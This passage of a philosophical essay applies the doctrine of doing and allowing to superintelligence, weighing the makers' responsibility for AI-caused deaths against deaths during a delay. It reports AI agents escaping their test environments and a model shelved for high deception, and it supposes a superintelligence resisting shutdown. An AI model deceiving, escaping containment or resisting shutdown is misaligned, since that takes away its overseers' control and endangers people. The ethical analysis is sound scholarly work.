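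An AI company could be in a similar position. Suppose its superintelligence is close to curing cancer when the staff discover that one of the system's drug factories is poisoning a nearby town. They could shut the system down, but that would delay the cures, so they let it keep running. On Quinn's account, the company kills the townspeople, even if nobody there does anything that day.

For this description to fit, the makers must know what the system is about to do, be able to stop it, and want it to continue. In the kind of catastrophe that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, the makers would be desperate to stop the system but unable to, so they would not be choosing to let it continue. To hold them responsible, one would have to look back to their decision to start it.

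In *The New Trolley Problem*, a paper about driverless cars, Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right conditions for doing harm. She imagines a log rolling down a hill toward her enemy. She could stop it with a large stone, but she wants her enemy to be hurt, so she does nothing. That may be very wrong, yet she does not seem to do the harm. A defender of Quinn could reply that being able to block a log does not amount to controlling it. Woollard's other example is harder to answer. A driver whose car is skidding toward a pedestrian is too frightened to swerve. The driver does not want the car to continue, but still does harm if it hits the pedestrian.

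Woollard's explanation is that people identify drivers with their cars and treat a car as an extension of the driver's body. If the makers of a superintelligence were related to it in the same way, whatever it did would be something they did, even if they froze in horror.

### Woollard on driverless cars

A driverless car is a good test of how far the idea extends, because nobody is related to it in quite the way a driver is related to an ordinary car. Woollard begins with a trolley taking a patient to the hospital. An innocent person is trapped on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the delay will kill the patient, and if he or she carries on, the trolley will crush the person on the track. Woollard thinks the driver must stop, and that the best explanation is that carrying on would be doing harm.

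She then replaces the trolley with a driverless car on a road too narrow for it to swerve. A pedestrian is trapped in front of it, and again the patient will die if it stops. Woollard argues that the car should stop too, and that any ethics of driverless cars that let it crush the pedestrian would be "utterly implausible". Lightning infringes nobody's rights when it strikes, but she thinks it would be a mistake to treat driverless cars the same way. The pedestrian is entitled to protection from the car even though no human is driving it.

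This does not establish who does harm if the car carries on. Woollard describes two ways to settle this. People could adopt a convention that someone, perhaps the car's owner, counts as doing what the car does. Or they could treat the car as an agent directly bound by the constraint, even if it is not really an agent. She doesn't regard such conventions as make-believe, because treating drivers as doing what their cars do may itself rest partly on convention, and drivers still have to obey the constraint. But she thinks existing concepts may not determine a single answer, and that a good answer may depend on which machines people build and the terms on which society allows them on the roads.

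Designers and users could therefore be in different positions. A designer decides in advance how a car will respond to new situations, while a user names a destination. Woollard discusses the view of Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves that designing and deploying a machine that will kill Agatha is hardly less wrong than killing her yourself, because the programmer's intentional action has a clear connection to her death. Woollard notes that it is less clear what they would say about a programmer who merely failed to program the machine not to kill. The makers of a superintelligence would almost certainly be in that programmer's position, since hardly anyone would deliberately train a system to wipe people out.

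Antti Kauppinen argues that users of driverless cars are responsible for creating a risky situation, so the cars should shift danger from bystanders to the people inside. Woollard thinks that responsibility for a risk may also matter indirectly, by helping to explain why a user counts as doing the harm that the car does. If so, the company that built and empowered a superintelligence would be much more strongly connected to the resulting deaths than a hospital that had asked it to design a vaccine.

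Woollard also considers whether the permission to allow harm still applies when no one is driving. In a case from Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd. A driverless car could brake and let the skid kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Keeling thought it too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard supposes that the car is empty, sets aside whether hitting the motorcyclist would be permissible, and asks who would bear the demand. People may often refuse to endanger themselves for others because their bodies belong to them. An empty car has no such claim, and its programmers have to give it some instruction for these situations anyway. As long as they are safe from legal liability and the task is technically manageable, telling the car to help burdens them no more than telling it to hold back.

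If the car has passengers and must put itself in the way of a crash, the passengers can object that it is putting their bodies in danger. Their complaint is no longer that someone is asking them to do too much, since they are not doing anything.

This matters for superintelligence because a catastrophe might include deaths that the system merely failed to prevent. If a system ran a country's hospitals and ignored an epidemic, it could not be excused, as an exhausted doctor might be, on the grounds that it had given enough. Its makers would struggle to make that excuse for it, since they had already taken on deciding how it would respond.

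Frances Kamm similarly divided the reasons against doing harm into those based on what the victim is owed and those based on the agent's personal point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. The first kind of reason therefore arguably applies to both. The second might not apply to a machine that has no subjective experiences. If killing is worse than letting die partly because each person has a special relationship to their own conduct, such a machine may have no such relationship. That part of the case against killing would then apply to an AI catastrophe only if the makers themselves did the killing.

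### When the system decides for itself

Suppose you teach someone to drive, and years later your pupil deliberately runs over and kills a rival. Your lessons helped make the killing possible, but most people would say that only your pupil killed the rival. Lawyers speak of an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. If a superintelligence is an agent in the way your pupil is, its makers might say that it killed people and that they merely failed to prevent it.

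This defense works only if the system acts for its own reasons. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves deny that machines can do so, at least in the near future. As Woollard reports, they place events on a continuum from intentional human acts to natural disasters, with autonomous machines closer to the disasters. They argue that acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, that these require consciousness, and that machines lack it. If they are right, there is no second agent for the makers to blame.

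Christian List disagrees. He compares AI systems to corporations, which can be responsible for what they do although they have no conscious experience. In his view, driverless cars already have beliefs and desires, and engineers could feasibly design them to make moral judgments and bear responsibility. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders use a less demanding standard. They count anything as a moral agent if it can act in ways whose outcomes people care about, including a web program that affects people's email. They call such programs accountable, but not morally responsible. Woollard thinks that agency in this minimal sense does not settle whether the constraint against doing harm applies.

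A superintelligence would presumably meet List's conditions more easily than a car, but that might not reduce its makers' responsibility much. Your pupil's decision gives you a defense because you had no reason to expect it. If the pupil had told you about the rival during the lessons, that defense would be much weaker. OpenAI had seen high levels of deception in GPT-6.1 Astra before shelving the model. If it had released the model, it could not have treated later deception as a surprising choice by an independent agent.

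Makers also shape a system's motives far more than a driving instructor shapes a pupil's. If training accidentally instilled a harmful aim, the system's decision to kill was partly a product of the makers' work. The makers would have a stronger defense if the system had behaved well for years and then reasoned its way to a murderous view that no test could have predicted. The defense also works better for those further back in the process. A chip manufacturer can point to the AI company's decision to build the system, and the people who made that decision were clearly responsible agents.

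### Makers who could still switch it off

A company that releases a dangerous system may have a second chance to prevent harm if it notices the danger while it can still shut the system down. Some philosophers call failing to take this chance "letting oneself do harm". In a case from Ingmar Persson, you feel a spasm beginning in your finger, which rests on the trigger of a gun. If you do not suppress the spasm, the gun will fire and kill someone. In a case from Jason Hanna, you put poison in a teapot this morning, and your victim will drink from it this afternoon unless you warn them. If you keep quiet, you fail to stop what you did this morning from becoming a killing, but you do not commit a further one.

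Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* describes two variations which suggest that letting yourself do harm falls somewhere between doing and allowing harm. In the first, you have time either to warn your victim or to rescue two strangers from a pond, and it seems that you should warn your victim. Ordinarily you should save the larger number, so letting yourself do harm seems worse than merely allowing it. In the second, two people are about to drink the tea, and you can reach them only by driving over a stranger who is trapped on the road. It seems that you must not. If keeping quiet were as bad as killing, it would be better to drive over the stranger, because you would kill one person instead of two.

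Persson thinks neither judgment is easy to defend. He finds it mysterious that what you are doing now should matter more than what you did this morning, and he sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in worrying more about your own victims than about other people's. Unruh prefers to treat these cases as an unusual kind of allowing harm, and to use a further argument to explain why your own earlier conduct matters. She adds that your original motive makes no difference to the judgments. Even if you hid the poison in the teapot to keep it from a murderer, you should still warn anyone about to drink the tea.

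Unruh thinks cases of letting oneself do harm are common, and her main example is climate change. If a government funds coal-fired power stations and its successors fail to limit the resulting damage 50 years later, the government lets itself do harm, because it is in an important sense still the same institution, even though different people run it. An AI company could be in the same position. If the company released a superintelligence in good faith and later learned that the system was preparing an attack, it would have stronger reasons than a bystander to shut the system down, even under a new chief executive. If it had only enough engineers to stop its own system or help contain a competitor's, it should probably deal with its own first, even if the competitor's threatened somewhat more people. But it would not be free to kill uninvolved people to reach the off switch.

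The choice becomes harder if the system is also saving lives. In Hanna's example, a threat you started last week is about to kill five people. You press a button that will save them but kill one other person. You can then press a second button that will cancel both effects. Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would tell you to press the second button, since it would be strange to forbid you to press the first and then let you leave its effects in place. Unruh points out that one could also argue against pressing the second button, because the five are now safe and pressing it would put them back in danger.

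A company would face a similar choice if its superintelligence were curing many patients but about to kill a smaller number of other people. The fact that the company did not cause the patients' diseases favors shutting the system down. If the system runs on the company's own servers, most of the accounts imply that shutting it down merely allows the patients to die, whereas leaving it on lets the company's own earlier act kill people. The number of patients might still be large enough to outweigh this difference.

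Unruh adds a button that you could press beforehand to disable the cancel button. She reasons that if you ought to reverse wrongful acts when you can, it seems you also ought not to deprive yourself of the ability to reverse them. A company does something similar when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If nobody can stop a harmful system, its makers are no longer letting themselves do harm, and whether they did the harm depends on how one describes the original release.

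### "Someone else would have built it"

A company might admit that its system killed people but offer the excuse that a competitor would have built the same thing. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz and Hans makes this excuse hard to accept. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder holds that Hans's readiness to step in does not reduce Franz's wrongdoing. The excuse would work equally well for Hans. If every company could point to the others, none would be responsible for a catastrophe that one of them had plainly caused.

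Bennett suggested that in Howard-Snyder's case of Victor's two assassins, Sassan and Baxter, what matters is that Victor died when he did, not merely that he died. Most of the other things Sassan could have done would have let Victor live a little longer, so Bennett could still say that Sassan did the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard-Snyder answered by changing the story so that Baxter's bullet would kill Victor at exactly the same moment.

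AI companies are unlikely to be as perfectly matched as Sassan and Baxter. If the nearest competitor were six months behind, holding back would give 8.2 billion people up to six more months each, or about 4 billion years of life in total. It would also give people more time to prevent the catastrophe altogether. Sassan also knew that he could turn his gun on Baxter instead. Companies can deal with competitors peacefully, for example by supporting a law that binds all AI companies, as Amodei does.

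A company has a better argument if it can show that its own system would be safer than the one a competitor would build. That could justify building the system, but the company would still be the one that built it.

### Is anyone responsible?

Andreas Matthias in 2004 and Robert Sparrow in 2007 argued that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap. As Woollard summarizes it, the machine cannot bear moral responsibility, and the people around it lack the control that responsibility requires. The usual example is an autonomous weapon that selects its own target and kills civilians. The commander may be able to say that nobody chose those victims, and it makes no sense to blame the weapon.

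Sven Nyholm replies that designers can and should avoid the gap by keeping the right kind of control. He thinks that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, it works under their supervision and defers to them, and we can hold them responsible much as we hold a superior responsible for a subordinate's work. Elena Popa argues instead that autonomous machines rely on human goals and values, so humans are always involved in what the machines do.

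As Woollard notes, Nyholm's reply works only if people build machines that meet his conditions. A superintelligence that could resist being switched off would not meet them, so his reply would fail in the worst catastrophes. But losing control of something is often a person's own fault. A drunk driver cannot escape responsibility for a crash by proving he was too drunk to steer. Similarly, if makers knowingly empowered a system they might be unable to stop, they controlled that decision and we can blame them for it. A gap in responsibility would remain if they had taken every reasonable precaution and the system still escaped. Even then, they might have done the harm without deserving blame for it.

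European officials are now dealing with a much smaller version of this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and entered other organizations' systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission's first requests to leading AI developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

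These questions are largely about control, which is the focus Nyholm would recommend. The Commission does not need to decide whether the companies broke into anyone's systems or let their agents do so. Euractiv noted in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the EU's AI Act requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. A company can breach that duty by doing nothing, so officials can hold it responsible for its own precautions without settling whether its model is an agent.

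The existing rules may not clearly cover rogue agents, though *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen considers them adequate. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and the agents got out during testing. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, while some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If the experts are right, a company could escape the Act's penalties because it had not yet released its system, even though the system had already affected people outside the company.

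## Why might doing harm be worse, and do the reasons hold here?

Even if a company that delays superintelligence only allows people to die, while a company whose superintelligence kills people has killed them itself, anyone who thinks the killing is harder to justify has to explain why. A patient who dies of cancer loses as much as a patient whom an AI kills. Most defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing explain the difference by appealing to people's rights over their bodies and belongings. They had drivers, doctors and rescuers in mind, and some of their reasons don't apply well to AI companies and governments.

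### Rights against interference

Philippa Foot distinguished rights against interference (negative rights) from rights to goods or services (positive rights). Your right not to be poisoned is negative, while a right to food would be positive. Foot held that interfering with someone is usually harder to justify than withholding help. People who do harm interfere with their victims, while people who allow harm at most withhold help, so doing harm is harder to justify. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* quotes her remark that we are inclined to think it worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to keep that money instead of donating it to Oxfam.

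Foot supported the priority of negative rights mainly with examples. In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Liu objects that this leaves the priority unexplained, and cites Alastair Norcross's suspicion that the reasoning is circular. We may think the right not to be poisoned is stronger than the right to food only because we already think killing is worse than letting die.

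Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to supply the missing argument. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he imagines a person trapped on a road, under a morality that treats killing and letting die alike. Others could run this person over whenever they stood to gain more than the person stood to lose. If the person stood to lose more, the others would have to stop, but only for that reason. The person's wishes would make no difference in either case. Quinn concluded that the person's body would belong to the human community. He argued that a body is yours only if your say over it can override the greater needs of others.

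Quinn also thought it incoherent to give positive rights priority over negative ones. Suppose we could save one person by killing two. If the right to be saved took priority over the right not to be killed, we would have to kill the two. But they would then be in danger of death, and their rights to be saved would together outweigh the one person's right. Alan Strudler and David Wasserman have criticized this step, as Woollard notes in her second survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*.

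Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's defense does not show what is special about negative rights. At most, she said, he had shown that people need some area in which their wishes come first. Ranking children's rights above adults' would also provide such an area, as would ranking rights over the upper half of the body above those over the lower half. These rankings seem arbitrary, but she thought the rationale for them was no worse than Quinn's.

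If Quinn is right, his argument applies directly to a company that goes ahead because it expects a superintelligence to save more lives than it takes. Even if the company's estimate is correct, the people it endangers would have no real say over their own survival if it were entitled to act on the numbers alone. Patients who die during a delay cannot make quite the same complaint, because nobody is destroying their bodies for the benefit of others. They could answer that a say over one's body is worth little to someone who is dying of cancer. Quinn's argument also does not explain why a person's say should count against a killer but not against someone who refuses to help.

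### Protection from imposition

*If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) sets out to fill that gap. In both of its main cases, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital. In the first, Victor is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. Bob could stop the boulder by driving his car in front of it, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think he may refuse. In the second, a boulder is blocking Bob's road, and he can get through only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think he must not push it, although the outcome would be the same as if he refused in the first case, with Victor dead and Bob alive.

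Woollard explains the difference with two kinds of imposition. Bob causally imposes on Victor if an unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from what Bob does to an effect on Victor's body or belongings. Victor would normatively impose on Bob if Bob had a duty to use his own body or belongings for Victor's sake. She argues that nothing belongs to you without some protection from both. If others could take your car apart whenever they needed to, or if you had to lend it whenever lending it would make the world better, you would have only a share in a common car. The doctrine provides both protections because it forbids other people to do harm to you and permits you to refuse to prevent harm to them, whereas rules about the upper and lower halves of the body would provide neither.

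Woollard's account also provides an answer to the dying patient. Your authority over your body lets you keep out other people's conduct, but it does not extend to nature or to other people's property. If a rainstorm soaks you while a bystander holds a spare umbrella, the bystander may be unkind but has not infringed your authority. Woollard considers a rival kind of belonging that would protect people equally from harms that others do or allow. Everyone would then have to use their own body to protect everyone else's, and nobody would be free to use their body for their own purposes.

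Liu offers a different repair, which even a consequentialist could accept. Letting someone die involves two evils, the loss of a life and the loss of the person's authority over it. Killing adds a third, because the killer also unjustly interferes with that authority. In Liu's example of this third evil, a neuroscientist tries to control your mind with a device that doesn't work. You lose nothing, but the neuroscientist has still wronged you. According to Liu, only intentional action can interfere in this way, which makes the account harder to apply to superintelligence. A company that empowers a system in good faith acts intentionally but doesn't intend to interfere with anyone's life, so it is unclear whether a catastrophe would involve the third evil.

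### How much burden does withholding spare anyone?

If a superintelligence kills people, its makers causally impose on them about as completely as anyone can. The permission to refuse help is harder to apply. Bob may keep his car because he would die if he gave it up, but a company that wants to sell its system would sacrifice nothing by going ahead. Withholding the system is the expensive choice, as it was for OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra. The main burden of empowering a dangerous system falls on the people it might harm, though they would include the company's own staff.

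Woollard's point is about authority as well as the burden of helping, so a duty to help could be an imposition even if it paid well. A government that forced engineers to spend years building a superintelligence to help the sick would be putting their bodies and minds at the service of others, and an engineer who refused could appeal to the doctrine. But a company has no body, and a duty to release a finished model would impose mainly on its property. Woollard holds that people have less authority over their property than over their bodies. Under the doctrine, a researcher who never joins an AI lab therefore has a much stronger permission not to help than a company with a working system on its servers.

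A state that declines to build its own superintelligence can say that it needs the money for schools or defense. That reason is not available to a state that stops a private lab from building one, because officials would not have to give the patients anything, only refrain from ordering the lab to stop. So even if the ban merely allows deaths, the state cannot justify it by the burden that patients would otherwise place on it.

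Woollard also discusses a case in which only one of the two protections applies. Most people think it is harder to justify destroying a rare and beautiful tree than letting it be destroyed. A tree has no belongings, so it has no authority that anyone could infringe. On her account, the difference arises because people may often refuse to take on a burden to save the tree. She adds that you may destroy one rare tree to save several others, which you may not do with people. The choice about superintelligence is nearly the opposite, because the permission to refuse a burden matters little and almost all the moral difference comes from the protection of those whom the system might kill.

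Companies and states can still justify withholding by pointing to danger to other people. The mountain rescue worker who leaves Charlie in the boulder's path does so to save two injured men, not to spare himself trouble. The doctrine supports this kind of reason too, because protecting some people can justify letting others die where it would not justify killing them. But the danger must be real. If tests showed that a superintelligence posed almost no threat, a company could hardly defend a long delay by appealing to its freedom not to help, because helping would require so little sacrifice.

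The burden of paying attention might also excuse people who allow harm. In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, Woollard argues that because nobody can consider every harmful consequence of their behavior, people must respond to the harms with some feature that makes them easy to notice. This could excuse someone whose purchases contribute in some obscure way to a distant accident. It does little to excuse people who delay superintelligence, since everyone knows that people die of disease and Amodei's forecast of cures is public. How a new AI system might cause a disaster is often harder to foresee.

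### What the victims would lose

Frances Kamm observes that a person you let die loses only the life they would have had with your help, and this is also part of her case for the doctrine. She argues that people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of you. Letting die can also be easier to justify than killing because the alternative is for someone to interfere with you.

Suppose a healthy woman of 30 would live to 85 without superintelligence and to 150 with it. If a delay means she dies at 85, she loses 65 years that she could have had only with the developers' help. If an AI kills her now, she loses 55 years that she would have had without the developers. On Kamm's view, she has a stronger claim against the developers to those 55 years than to the other 65.

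This reason applies to nearly everyone alive today, but it might weaken over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm accepts that some killings share the features of letting die, and that these are no worse than letting die. If a superintelligence were keeping a patient alive by adjusting her drugs every hour and then poisoned her, she would lose only life that the system was giving her, which is the first of Kamm's features. The case would still lack the second, because requiring a company to keep its system from poisoning patients hardly counts as interfering with the company for their sake.

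### What holding people responsible presupposes

Samuel Scheffler defended a distinction of this kind without deciding exactly where the line falls. He argued that to hold yourself to any moral requirement, you have to see yourself as in charge of your conduct. Regulating your conduct is something you do, not something you let happen, so you already attach special importance to what you do. He then argued that moral requirements must reflect that importance. If morality only told people to produce the best available outcome, they would have to see themselves and one another as mere instruments for producing it. Yet people who hold each other responsible think someone can deserve blame even when blaming them wouldn't have good effects.

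People treat AI companies as responsible in this way. When European officials questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, they asked how each company secured its own models, not what else it could have done to make the internet safer. Companies accept the same division of labor when they publish safety rules for their own systems.

Scheffler's argument requires some distinction between what people do and what they allow, but it doesn't show how much weight the distinction should have or whether a government's ban counts as doing or allowing. Withholding is also a way of regulating one's conduct. A board that studies its options and votes to delay has made a decision, and it must answer for the consequences even if it only allowed them.

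People who reject the doctrine may need something very like it. Woollard, in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, argues that anyone whose theory of right action differs from consequentialism in its implications should accept either the doctrine or a replacement, partly because such theories must distinguish respecting a value from promoting it. Someone who protests that no company may gamble with other people's lives, however good the odds, relies on such a distinction. They would have to explain why the protest does not apply equally to people who leave others to die of disease.

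### The cousins in the bathtub

The best-known attack on the doctrine started with dying patients. In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but accepted that doctors could stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, replied that a patient with incurable throat cancer might suffer longer if doctors merely stopped treatment than if they gave a lethal injection. In his bathtub case, Smith drowns his cousin for an inheritance, and Jones watches his own cousin drown for the same reason. Rachels thought they acted equally badly because they had the same motive. He thought killing seems worse than letting die because people mostly hear about killings by murderers with selfish motives, while they usually hear about letting die only when humane doctors do it.

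Quinn replied that the doctrine concerns justification, which neither man has. Other critics questioned whether the two cases are alike. Scott Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, restates a third case he first published in 2018. The child falls into the water by accident, as in Jones's case, but Jones refuses to let him drown and insists on killing him instead. Hill thinks this is worse than letting him drown, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

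Zak Kopeikin objected that Hill's killer might seem worse only because he prefers to kill. In Kopeikin's version, each man finds the child already drowning and flips a coin to decide whether to hold him under or to watch. The coins land differently, so one man holds the child under and the other watches, yet neither seems worse. Hill shares this reaction but distrusts it. When people notice that two drunk drivers differed only in whether a family happened to be on the sidewalk, the driver who killed the family no longer seems to have acted worse. Hill argues that the coin has the same effect, because it draws attention to luck and so hides any difference between the acts.

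Hill also compares two other cases. In the first, you spend $3,400 over four years on video games, fancy beer, dental work, internet service and children's books, when the money could have saved a child's life. In the second, you get the same things by pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Only the spending seems permissible. This contrast is persuasive about ordinary people, but it doesn't transfer easily to an AI company. The spender would have to give up those purchases to save the child, whereas a company with a safe and profitable superintelligence could save patients and make money.

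Kamm doubts that even Smith and Jones are morally equal. She holds that if killing one of them would bring the child back to life, we could kill Smith but not Jones. A milder version of her test concerns who must pay to repair the harm. If a company's AI released a virus, a government could reasonably take everything the company owned to pay for treatment. The government would need a further argument to do the same to a company that had merely withheld a system that could have treated a natural epidemic.

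Shelly Kagan, although he rejects the doctrine, found a more general mistake in Rachels's method. Rachels assumed that if the difference between killing and letting die mattered at all, it would matter in every pair of otherwise identical cases. Kagan traced this to the "additive assumption", that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. He asked why the features should not combine in some other way, such as multiplication. If they multiply, a difference that matters in some pairs may have no effect in others, just as tripling a number changes nothing if the number is zero. *The Significance of Value Additivity* illustrates non-additive value with mediocre football players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

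Richard Trammell made the related point that two wines may be different even if you cannot tell them apart after someone has mixed both with green persimmon juice. Similarly, Smith and Jones are both willing to kill a child for money, which could easily keep us from noticing a subtler difference between them.

Kagan's objection also limits what defenders can infer from their own cases, since the distinction might matter a great deal on a mountain road and much less in a decision about technology. Companies that delay to test for danger have a reason that Jones lacked. But if a company knew its superintelligence was safe and withheld it from hospitals to drive up the price, its position would be close to Jones's, because it would be letting people die for money when it could easily save them.

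### Clean hands

Even if the bathtub cases fail, it can seem strange to worry about your own part in a death when you could prevent many others. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard asks whether the doctrine is just a fetish about clean hands. Ingmar Persson's charge of moral self-indulgence would apply to a developer who let a million people die of disease so that nobody could blame his system for a death.

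In a 1976 essay, Bernard Williams thought this charge was fair when someone focuses on their own virtue rather than on the people affected. But someone who refuses to kill may be thinking only of the victim. Quinn's and Woollard's defenses support this answer because they derive the rule against doing harm from the victim's authority over their own body. On their view, a company must not kill people because people's lives belong to them, and the company's conscience is irrelevant.

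What people do after refusing to take part may show whether they care only about not doing harm themselves. An engineer with only that concern can resign from a lab and do nothing more. If the engineer also cares about the people at risk, they will try to persuade former colleagues to stop, or support safety rules that bind every lab.

Concern for victims also seems to favor doing harm when that would save more people. Suppose a company could prevent a reckless competitor from killing a thousand people, but only by empowering a system that would kill a hundred others. Quinn and Woollard could answer that the hundred people's bodies still belong to them, however many others are in danger. A critic could reasonably ask why the hundred people's authority over their own bodies should count for more than the thousand's.

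*Shouldn't it matter to the victim* objects that the difference between doing and allowing harm does not matter, in the right way, to potential victims. Someone with a fatal illness and someone whom an AI is about to kill both want to live, and neither gains much from knowing whether another person did the harm or allowed it. Defenders of the distinction can reply that people care about more than survival. They might accept a slightly higher risk of dying from disease in return for a guarantee that nobody will sacrifice them for the general good. But most people probably would not accept a much higher risk of death for the same guarantee.

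A commenter on the essay suggested that our instincts come from experience. If you don't drive a sick person to the hospital, someone else might, but a person you have run over has lost that chance. On this explanation, the scale of a delay matters, because competitors can still help patients if one company holds back a system, but nobody else can help them under a worldwide ban.

### Do patients have a claim on the technology?

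A company's permission to refuse help would be weaker still if the people who will die during a delay had a right to its system. Kai Draper argues that need can create rights over other people's property. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes an example in which someone is sheltering from gunfire behind your car. If you drive away to save your own life, your ownership and your need together outweigh the other person's need. But if you only want to protect the paintwork, their need prevails and you harm them unjustly. By this standard, a company that shut down a lifesaving system to raise its share price would unjustly harm the people who needed it. It would have a much better defense if the system was preparing to attack people, including the company's own staff, and it shut the system down for that reason.

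Woollard prefers to say that need can outweigh an owner's authority without giving the needy person a right of ownership. In *If This Is My Body*, she accepts that if a stranger has a heart attack in front of you, you might have to drive them to the hospital, even if this seriously damages your car. She thinks people must sacrifice a lot in immediately present emergencies, but owe only regular, moderate contributions of time and money to solving a continuing problem such as severe poverty.

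Disease and aging are continuing problems in this sense, so on Woollard's view a company would probably owe patients a moderate contribution. It could make one by giving medical researchers cheap access to safer systems while withholding superintelligence. But her limits are meant to protect owners from large sacrifices, and selling a safe superintelligence would be no sacrifice. Patients would therefore have a strong complaint against a company that withheld one for purely commercial reasons.

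Who owns the technology is also debatable. Woollard uses "belonging" in a moral sense that need not match the law. Her theory allows many views about what belongs to whom, and she does not think that owning something rules out taxing it to help others. Someone might argue that a system trained on the writing of millions of people belongs partly to the public. If it did, Woollard's rule about barriers that belong to the victim might imply that a company did harm to patients by switching the system off.

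Even if patients had a right to the technology, they would not be entitled to have others killed to deliver it. Kamm imagines that poisonous snakes will reach a town within hours and kill everyone who has not had anti-venom. You are driving five healthy people to the hospital to get it, but one healthy person is blocking the road, and you can arrive in time only by running that person over. Even if the five have paid for the anti-venom and have every right to it, you may not run the person over. The same limit would apply to patients who owned a share in a superintelligence. They could insist that the company work quickly to make it safe, but not that it go ahead by killing other people.

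## What happens to the distinction when the harms are uncertain?

In most of the cases philosophers use to test the doctrine of doing and allowing, everyone knows what will happen. For example, if Bob pushes a boulder down a slope, Victor will die. A superintelligence, by contrast, might kill everyone or nobody. Deaths during a delay are closer to certain, though nobody knows how many. Defenders of the doctrine therefore need to explain how strong the reason against killing people is when an act only might kill them.

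Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised this problem for people who think some kinds of act are always wrong. In their main example, as *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes it, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody is sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If you think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but not always wrong to kill an attacker, you have to decide how sure you must be that the skier is an attacker before you may shoot.

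### Banning every risk of killing

The strictest answer is that you may act only if you are certain you will not do harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that this approach would forbid almost everything, because nearly any act has some chance of breaking nearly any rule. Courts could never punish anyone, since no jury can be certain that a defendant is guilty, and nobody could drive. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, cite figures showing that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents involve deaths. A lifetime of driving therefore carries about a 1% chance of being in a fatal crash. Under such a ban, a company could never empower a superintelligence, however well it had tested the system. The ban would also prevent a government from sending officers to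 close the company's data center, because they might hit a pedestrian on the way.

The ban could instead cover only acts that are certain to kill. Huemer replies that it would then hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. Under this rule, a company could launch a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone if the expected benefits were large enough.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker uses everyday risks to argue that deontologists cannot consistently oppose advanced AI. He would accept even a substantial risk of extinction, because he thinks AI is the only plausible way for people alive today to avoid dying. He answers the objection that AI could kill people by pointing out that you might also run someone over on your way to work, or give someone the flu by talking to them. He adds that anyone who argues about which numbers to believe has conceded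 the case to consequentialism.

Decker is right that the mere possibility of killing someone cannot make an act wrong, but his conclusion about numbers doesn't follow. A deontologist can hold that a risk of killing people must be very small, or that the expected benefits must be many times greater than the expected harm. Both rules use numbers, but neither makes the rightness of an act depend only on its consequences.

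A deontologist can also distinguish driving from empowering a superintelligence. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, builds on Woollard's idea that nothing belongs to you if you must always use it for other people's sake. If you could never put anyone at any risk, you could not cook, drive or play sports, and you would have little authority over your own body and belongings. Unruh concludes that the doctrine itself permits some risky behavior, but only if the risk is small and a prohibition would be a serious burden. A man who enjoys dropping stones from his balcony onto the pavement may not do so, because he could take up another hobby. A company that launched a superintelligence with a 5% chance of killing everyone would have a weaker case than this man, since its risk is enormous and it could sell safer systems instead.

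The legal scholar Barbara Fried makes a better argument from everyday risks in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015). She criticizes contractualism, a family of views on which you must be able to justify your conduct to each person separately, without adding up small benefits to many people. Fried argues that most unintended harm comes from ordinary activities that put others at some risk, and that any workable rule for these activities must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. If she is right, anyone who thinks driving should be allowed already accepts trade-offs between people. But they could still hold that a death they cause counts for more in those trade-offs than one they fail to prevent.

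### Setting a limit on risk

Another approach sets a limit on the chance of doing harm. Good enough consequences can justify an act below the limit, but nothing can justify one above it.

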